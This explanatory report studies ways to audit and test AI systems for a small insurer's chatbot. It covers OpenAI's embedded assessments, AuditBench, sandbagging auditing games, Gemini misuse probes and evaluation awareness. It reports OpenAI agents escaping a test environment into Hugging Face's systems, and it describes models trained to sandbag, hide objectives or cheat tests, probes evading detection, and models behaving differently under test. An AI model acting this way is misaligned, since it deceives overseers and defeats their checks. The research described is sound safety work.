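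Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving auditors white-box access. An auditor could leak weights or trade secrets, and privacy law or export controls may restrict who can see certain data. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements used in other industries, such as monitored company laptops, work on the company's premises, and "clean teams" that see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that runs an evaluation inside protected hardware so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but they have tried it only with small models that were not in commercial use.

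If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. The insurer could apply the same rule when comparing vendors. It shouldn't assume a model is unsafe because the vendor won't share documents, but it has no reason to give that vendor the benefit of the doubt.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

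Much of an audit's value depends on the terms of access. Outside evaluators have often tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests cannot catch problems that arise earlier, while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

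On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

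Apollo has the broadest stated question, which is whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would spend four months examining whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits access to agreed claims, models and periods. The company can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

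METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that METR can decide what to investigate within that assessment, and that the scope of a second assessment, on OpenAI's monitors, was still under discussion. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

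Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. The work may well make the models safer, but it resembles technical help more than an audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The non-profit lab has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.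 Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like".

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR accepts none for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This removes one conflict of interest, but the work still costs money. Apollo's six people for four months come to 24 person-months, which would cost $480,000 at $20,000 each. A free assessment therefore needs someone else willing to fund it, and few ordinary businesses could expect one.

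### Limits on talking to staff

Auditors learn where to look by talking with employees. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also prevent it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

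Suppose 5 of 100 employees know about a serious problem, and an auditor interviews ten. The auditor has about a 42% chance of interviewing at least one of the five if the ten are picked at random, but the chance could be zero if the company picks them, even when nobody lies. In that case, ten reassuring interviews are weak evidence that no problem exists.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what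 the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

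Both sides have a point, since the access is deeper than a test through a public interface but falls short of what Altman promised. Early reports from the pilot support the critics. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". If that account is right, Apollo may be unable to answer most of its four questions, however skilled its team is.

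Time can be as limiting as access. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer visit might have helped them more than access to more files.

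### Whether the readiness dates held

AAL-2 was partly achieved by the forecast date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR assessed the companies as a whole, as AAL-2 requires, and plans to repeat the assessment periodically. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

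The OpenAI pilots add other parts of AAL-2, such as training records and some staff interviews, but only for narrow questions. Neither the pilots nor METR's review is clearly a complete AAL-2 audit, so the forecast of early to mid-2026 looks optimistic. AAL-3 looks further away because it requires assessors to have the authority to examine any system or decision, and OpenAI still decides what each assessor can see. An AAL-3 audit there in early 2027 would need a very different agreement.

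### Running costs for a small deployer

Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit costs three times the insurer's $100,000 budget. It would also examine only the vendor's model, leaving out the insurer's instructions, documents and filters, which can all make the chatbot's answer about chest pain better or worse. The insurer should read any audit its vendor publishes and spend its own money on assessing the chatbot.

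Computing is a small part of the cost of testing a simple chatbot and a larger part for an agent, which may take dozens of steps to complete one task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The total was about $40,000, or about $1.84 a run, although the price varies widely with the model and the task.

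The 30,000 trials behind the insurer's original claim would cost $600 in computing at two cents an answer. If the chatbot became an agent that books appointments, at $1.84 a trial, the same test would cost about $55,000, and three million trials would cost about $5.5 million.

Human reviewers often cost more than computing. If a clinician takes two minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the larger test would cost $100,000, which is the insurer's whole budget. A language model can do most of the judging for much less, but clinicians still have to check its judgments on a sample that includes dangerous answers.

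### Singapore's pilots with deployers and testers

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants tested whole applications, such as an assistant with its documents and filters, rather than the underlying models alone.

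The pilot's report, published that May, found that the work starts well before anyone runs a test. Deployers had to work out which risks mattered in their own setting. Nobody had the right test data ready, so people had to create realistic and difficult cases, often with help from AI. A vendor's ready-made test suite may therefore save less money than the insurer would expect from its price, because clinicians still have to write the cases about urgent symptoms.

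The report also recommends testing an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. A deployer can often do this even when the model is a black box. The insurer can't see the model's activations, but it can see which policy document the chatbot retrieved and whether its filter recognised the symptoms. If the filter missed them, engineers know what to repair. This access costs the insurer almost nothing because it owns those parts.

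The participants concluded that human review alone doesn't scale, but that a language model used as a judge needs careful design and calibration against human judgments. Simpler checks are sometimes faster and cheaper. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that an answer contains the emergency number.

These lessons come from practitioners' experience. The pilot didn't compare methods under controlled conditions, so it provides no detection rates for a trade study. In July 2025 Singapore followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still brings deployers and testers together and now also covers AI agents.

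### When a shortage rules a method out

The team should treat the minimum access each method needs as a constraint, and remove any method that it lacks the access to run before scoring the rest. Otherwise, high scores on other criteria can outweigh a missing input that makes a method unusable. Suppose the team scores options out of ten for detection, computing cost and access, and adds up the points. A probe scores 9, 10 and 0, for a total of 19, and a monitor that reads only text scores 6, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. The probe ranks first, although the insurer can't run it because it has no access to the model's activations.

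The insurer can then look for a feasible way to use the probe. The vendor might run it on the insurer's behalf, or the insurer might switch to a model whose weights are openly available. Each is a separate option with its own price and upkeep. Switching models would also mean repeating the chatbot's tests, which could easily cost more than the probe saves.

A shortage of skill is harder to notice because the method still produces a report. If a red team's questions provoke half of the chatbot's dangerous faults, but testers without medical training recognise only 40% of the resulting bad answers, the team detects 20% of the faults. The insurer can check the testers' skill cheaply by asking them to assess 50 answers that clinicians have already judged. If they do badly, the insurer can add a clinician to the team, which raises the price, or drop the red team.

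Hiring also takes time. If the insurer needs ten weeks to recruit a clinician and has eight before launch, the red team is infeasible for this launch even if the budget covers it. Similarly, a monitor that sends alarms to a reviewer is infeasible at night if the insurer can staff the desk only during the day. Outside working hours, the monitor could instead show the emergency number automatically, which requires no reviewer.

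## Evaluation protocols that compare methods on equal terms

After the insurer drops the options it can't afford or run, it may still have a red team, a larger benchmark and a monitor to choose from. To rank them, it needs to know what share of the chatbot's faults each would find. It can seldom learn this from suppliers' figures, because each supplier tests its own product in its own way. The insurer will usually have to test the methods side by side under an evaluation protocol, which fixes the targets, the budget, the baseline, the scoring and the number of runs.

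### Why published results are hard to compare

Changing the targets in a test can affect the result more than changing the method. The detection rate of the classifier in Anthropic's programming assistant ranged from 19% to 89% across three tests, although the tests may have used different versions of the classifier. If three vendors had each published one of those results, a buyer would have ranked the vendors with little justification.

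Testing budgets also differ. Suppose one red team reports eight faults after 200 hours and another reports five after 40. The second team found more faults per hour, but testers tend to find the easy faults early, so we can't tell how many it would have found in 200 hours.

Monitors have adjustable thresholds, and setting a monitor to raise more alarms lets it catch more harmful cases. If monitor C detects 55% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1% and monitor D detects 70% at a rate of 5%, the buyer can't tell which would detect more at the same false alarm rate. The vendors would have to rerun one monitor with its threshold set to match the other's false alarm rate.

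Results also depend on who uses the tool. A vendor's own researchers know which outputs to ignore, while the insurer's staff would be seeing them for the first time.

### What the official guidance covers

NIST has published the closest thing to official rules. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers defining objectives, choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March. In August it released another draft, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). This draft sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and comments on it closed on 6 October.

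NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) builds on AI 800-2. NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring advanced AI. Its document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover red teaming, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. All this guidance is about evaluating AI systems, so a team comparing assurance methods has to adapt it.

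According to the NAAIMES document, evaluators should always score the outputs of different models by the same criteria, but they need not always use the same prompts. If they want to know what each model can do at its best, a prompt that suits only one of them makes the comparison unfair. Similarly, the insurer should score a red team and a benchmark by the same rule but let the red team write its own questions, because nobody sells a red-teaming service limited to a benchmark's questions.

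### Planted faults, equal budgets and a baseline

The insurer can calculate what share of faults a method finds if it plants the faults itself, but not for natural faults, because nobody knows how many of those the chatbot has. The insurer could make 30 test copies of the chatbot, plant one fault in each of 20, and leave the other 10 unchanged. In one copy, it might add an instruction that makes the chatbot suggest a routine appointment whenever a member mentions money. In another, it might delete jaw pain from the filter's list of urgent symptoms. The insurer can make both changes without access to the model's weights.

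The team should confirm that each planted fault changes the chatbot's behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to "sandbag", or hide what they can do, unless the input contained a password. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least ten percentage points and the rise was statistically significant over 100 questions. The insurer could put the same 100 conversations to each faulty copy and to the original, and check that the faulty copy gives more dangerous answers.

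The unchanged copies reveal false alarms. Without them, a method that flagged every copy as faulty would get a perfect score. Ten copies are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, since even ten correct verdicts would be compatible with a rate of about 26%. An unchanged copy may also have natural faults, so clinicians should check any problem a method reports there before the team counts it as a false alarm. The people who run the methods must not know which copies are which.

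Every method then gets the same budget. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), AI 800-2 sets the budget for agents in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens. The limit keeps an agent from winning by using far more computing than its rivals. Tokens can't be used to compare a red team with a benchmark, so the insurer would have to set the budget in money and include its own staff's time. It may need to try two amounts, because the better method can depend on the budget. For $10,000, a benchmark might find eight faults and a red team five, while for $20,000 the benchmark might still find eight and the red team ten.

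The baseline is the insurer's existing tests, run on the same copies. If those tests find nine of the 20 faults, and the tests and the red team together find 13, the red team adds four. A supplier that reported only its own total would take credit for faults the insurer could already find.

Finally, the team needs separate copies for tuning. If a vendor adjusts its monitor after seeing the 20 faults, a good score on them mainly shows that the adjustment worked. The vendor could tune on eight other copies, and the insurer would open the final 20 only once. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

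Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because developers may train models on published questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds AI tests, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. (CAISSI is the new name of the NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2.) The draft suggests that evaluators put unique sequences, called canary strings, in test files so they can later check whether a model has seen the files. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST also began a programme in July 2026 that withholds the test data entirely from developers.

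### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

A red team or an AI agent may find a fault in one run and miss it in the next, so one run per target is weak evidence of its reliability. But more runs on the same targets can't show how a method would perform on new ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its February 2026 report AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

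The insurer wants the second kind of answer because it cares about faults it hasn't thought of. If it tests a method on m faults with r runs on each, the standard error of the average detection rate is

√(B/m + W/(mr))

where B is the variance between faults, because some are harder to find, and W is the variance between runs on the same fault. Suppose the average detection rate is 50%, B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. With 200 runs to spend, the insurer could test ten faults 20 times each, for a margin of about ±19 percentage points, or 100 faults twice each, for about ±8. More faults are usually the better purchase, although someone has to plant and check them.

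Scores vary because some questions are harder than others and because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. The balance between the two depends on the task. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found two sets of tasks on which a group of the models averaged about 83%. These models were fairly consistent on each word problem about simple tables, but some problems were much harder than others. On logical fallacies, the models were less consistent from one attempt to the next. NIST separates the two sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This technique often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions.

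Running both methods on the same faults makes the comparison more precise. Suppose method A finds 60 of 100 faults and method B finds 50. If each method were tested on a different set of 100, the difference would be 10 ± 14 points, which could easily be due to chance. Now suppose they are tested on the same set, where both find 45 of the faults, A alone finds 15, and B alone finds five. They agree on the other 80 faults, so only the split of 15 to five helps show which is better. The difference is now 10 ± 9 points. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4% under McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

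The paired results also show which methods to combine. Together, A and B find 65 faults, so a team that already uses A would find five more by adding B.

### Scoring the conclusion

A red team could collect 40 dangerous answers among 300 transcripts and still report only that the chatbot is "sometimes unhelpful", which wouldn't tell the insurer's engineers what to repair. The protocol should therefore score the final report, for example on whether it correctly calls the copy faulty and whether it names the behaviour and its trigger. For a monitor, the conclusion to score is the decision of the person who reads the alarms, so the test has to include that person.

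The protocol should also set how many guesses a report may contain. A list of 50 possible problems would probably include the right one, but engineers would have to investigate the other 49.

A language model can score the reports if people check a representative sample, as NAAIMES recommends. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says some studies have found that automated graders favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. If two vendors' tools write their reports with different models, this bias could decide the ranking.

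### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools help an investigator find hidden behaviour in a language model, and it follows most of these rules. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to behave in one of 14 undesirable ways and not to admit it. One copy always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

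They made four versions of each, 56 models in all. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behaviour. Within each half, some models received a weaker form of training against confession, which teaches a model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the rest received a stronger form, which also penalises answers that confess. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

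An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if a language model judged at least one guess correct. In the baseline configuration, the agent could only chat with the model and set the model's general instructions. Each of the 12 other configurations added one tool. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each of the 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

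| Configuration | What the agent can do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with automatic prompts | Receive the model's continuations of up to 100 varied pieces of raw text at once | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic prompts | Receive messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | Receive answers whose opening words another model chose | 51.6% |
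| Baseline | Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | Write each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Read summaries of 50 conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal answers with answers after a change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The best tool raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, and honesty steering lowered it by 13. Honesty steering and the four remaining tools needed access to the model's internals. Those four helped with some models, but none matched the three best tools, which needed only inputs and outputs, so a buyer without white-box access can still use them.

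The averages hide large differences between the four groups of models. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, it must have averaged about 31% on the two trained on transcripts. On the hardest group, which was trained on transcripts and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools scored below the baseline and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A team that expected its own problems to be like those in this group would have little reason to use any of the tools.

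A tool with a poor average can still find something the baseline misses. On models that defer to users who are wrong, the agent with Petri succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the baseline. But on models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the baseline. Running some investigations with Petri and some without might work better than running them all the same way.

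AuditBench's design leaves some gaps for a trade study. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The budget covers only the text the agent itself writes. The best tools also use a second model to write prompts, and they query the target many times, so a trade study should count their extra computing.

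Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the models for tuning the tools. However, their reported counts for two of the tuning behaviours include all four versions of each, so the overall averages appear to include the tuning models. The effect is probably small, since a ten-point gain from tuning on those 12 models would raise a tool's average by about two points.

The 896 runs per configuration cover only 14 behaviours, so they are not 896 independent tests. Treating them as independent would give the best tool's gain a margin of about ±4.5 points. To estimate how the tool would do on new behaviours, it is better to treat the 14 behaviours as the sample. If the gain varied between them with a standard deviation of 35 points (an invented figure), the true average gain could be anywhere from about two to 43 points. The tool would probably still be better than the baseline, but by an uncertain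 amount.

### The gap between tools and investigators

Some tools did well when Sheshadri and colleagues examined their output directly but did little to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often failed to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the automatic version found reliably. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The automatic versions helped because they chose varied prompts for the agent.

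A noisy tool can also distract an investigator from work that would have succeeded. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the baseline agent did, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the agent did five points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

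An agent with good evidence may not understand what it means. For the model that cheats on programming tests, one tool identified activation features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries clearly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents concluded that it was sycophantic. Such evidence is much easier to recognise if someone has already named the behaviour.

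A vendor's demonstration usually names the fault to look for. If the insurer watches a tool highlight exactly the right sentence in a transcript, it might overestimate how much the tool would help staff who don't know what to look for. The insurer would learn more by giving the tool to the people who will use it, along with a few copies of the chatbot whose faults they don't know.

The size of the gap may depend on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect it to narrow as agents become more capable, and they think better set-ups could improve on their results. They tested the tools with only one investigator model and report their main results for only one base model. The ranking could change if the insurer's investigators are people or a much stronger agent.

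### Auditing games with human teams

Human teams have tried similar investigations in auditing games, in which one group plants a fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which the target was a model trained to pursue the objective of exploiting errors in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it.

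In Taylor and colleagues' harder game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three benign. It also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to provoke false alarms. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and a referee had to find its evidence clear.

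The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models, and the only model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. The red team had trained that model to imitate a real but weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team now doubted its earlier correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Its final verdicts were correct for two of the five models.

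Lack of time may explain that result. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same kind of training would probably have exposed the other sandbagger and cleared one more benign model, for a total of four correct classifications. They warn that success after the answers are known is weak evidence of what a blinded team could do.

The two games don't show that hidden objectives are easier to find than sandbagging, because the teams, the faults, the scoring and the effort put into misleading the teams all differed. Neither game provides a usable detection rate. One correct verdict out of five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single blue team can't support quantitative estimates.

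Collecting more data this way is hard because skilled auditors are scarce, and a team can't play the same game again once it has seen the answers. At 32 person-hours per model, the pace of the game's first phase, AuditBench's 11,648 investigations would have taken about 370,000 person-hours. An agent can start each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can change one tool and repeat the whole test.

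Games with human investigators still test things AuditBench doesn't, including false alarms on benign models and opponents who plan for the investigators' methods. The insurer could use agents to compare many tools cheaply, then have its own staff try the best two on copies they haven't seen.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internals. A behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse, in which case the detection rates overestimate how often these methods would find natural faults.

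Taylor and colleagues see reasons their results could err in either direction. Their password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that choose to sandbag. But such models might reveal the choice in their written reasoning, while the password-locked models underperformed without any such reasoning. The red team also worked hard to hide the faults, which wouldn't happen with accidental ones.

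If the insurer wants to estimate how many faults remain, it matters a lot whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Suppose a red team finds 12 of 20 planted faults and six natural ones. If both kinds are equally likely to be found, the chatbot had about ten natural faults, of which four remain. If natural faults are half as likely to be found, it had about 20, of which 14 remain.

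Comparisons between methods are safer because an error that affects every method equally doesn't change their ranking. But AuditBench shows that how a fault is planted can favour some methods over others. On document-trained models with weaker training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

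The best response is to plant faults in several ways and report the results for each. If one method does best in every group, the objection is much weaker. If the best method varies by group, the team has to judge which group most resembles the faults it fears. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which of their groups is closest to future models, but the insurer knows a little more about its own chatbot. It could ask one person to alter the instructions, another to corrupt documents and a third to weaken the filter, then check whether the same method does best on all three.

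The team can also use natural faults that it already knows about, for example by testing the methods on an old version of the chatbot with a fault that engineers later repaired. AuditBench reports a natural fault in its own models. A scan of 11,060 investigation transcripts showed that some models didn't stop at the end of an answer and went on to invent the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was an error in an average of 11.2% of those models' training pairs. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The faulty versions would make good test targets because nobody designed the fault and its cause is known.

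Known natural faults are also a biased sample, because somebody has already found them. If the insurer's old benchmark found most of them, a test on these faults will overstate how well the benchmark detects faults in general. Faults found through members' complaints are fairer targets, though there may be only a few.

If doubt remains, the insurer can calculate how much the results on planted faults would have to differ from those on natural faults to change its decision. In the earlier example, the red team raised the number of faults found from nine to 13 out of 20, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the insurer would still buy the red team for a gain of ten points, its decision would be the same even if the gain on natural faults were half as large.

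## Why methods that test well fail in deployment

Suppose the best monitor in the insurer's comparison caught 95% of the dangerous answers in the test copies. That figure depends on the messages, chatbot and reviewers in the test, all of which may be different after launch. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often can't predict how AI systems will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. Several things can make performance after launch differ from the test results, and the insurer can look for each of them before launch.

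### Real inputs differ from test inputs

Engineers use examples to train a monitor and choose its alarm threshold. If deployment inputs differ from those examples in a way that affects the monitor's score, the error rates measured in testing no longer apply.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from Google DeepMind. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones, on conversations that become malicious over several turns, and on attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The long prompts contained whole collections of computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came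 before, after or within the code.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe that averages over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
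| New design, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores across every token, so a harmful request of 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of the result. A buyer who had tested the probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss about one attack in seven, but it missed almost every attack in a long prompt.

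Training on long prompts solved this problem but cost 22 times as much, because their activations don't fit in the processors' memory. The new design avoids most of that cost. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful request. But each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, and one related design that missed none of the long attacks also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

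The new probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of disguised ones, and no classifier in the study was best on every type of input. Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used only when the probe's score was uncertain. The combination used Flash on about 8% of cases and had a lower error than either classifier alone. This error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a buyer with other priorities might rank the options differently. The error bars are also wide, and many overlap. Google has since put probes into user-facing Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work.

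If a team knows the detection rate for each type of input, it can estimate the rate in real use as

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each w is the share of real harmful cases that are of one type, and each d is the detection rate for that type. If a tenth of real attacks were long, the simple probe would detect about 78% of all attacks. If half were long, it would detect about 44%. The insurer can look up some of these shares in its call records, but the formula only covers types that somebody has thought to test.

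To test for this problem before launch, the insurer could take 100 short messages about urgent symptoms and change one thing at a time. It could place each message after a 30-page policy document, spread it over six turns, or add spelling mistakes. If the monitor detects 95 of the original messages but only 60 when they follow the document, the team knows what to repair, which it wouldn't if it had changed everything at once.

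### The model recognises the test

Benchmark questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, while real messages seldom are. A model may be able to use this difference to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave more carefully in a test than in use, or less carefully if it treats the test as a simulation in which nobody gets hurt.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real interactions. The researchers showed each model records from 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three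 commercial families.

These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on details of the method. Among the real interactions, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the interactions seemed.

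The most recent figure for unprompted awareness comes from Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. According to the news site Forkast, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when set to reason at length. That doesn't mean that 41.1% of the results are wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that an overall rate mixes several ways of thinking about a test, which have different effects on what the model does next.

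In experiments, signs that a model is being tested have real but uneven effects on its behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 openly available models in several wordings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests in the original wording and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. A benchmark whose prompts mentioned a grader in this way would understate compliance by about a quarter.

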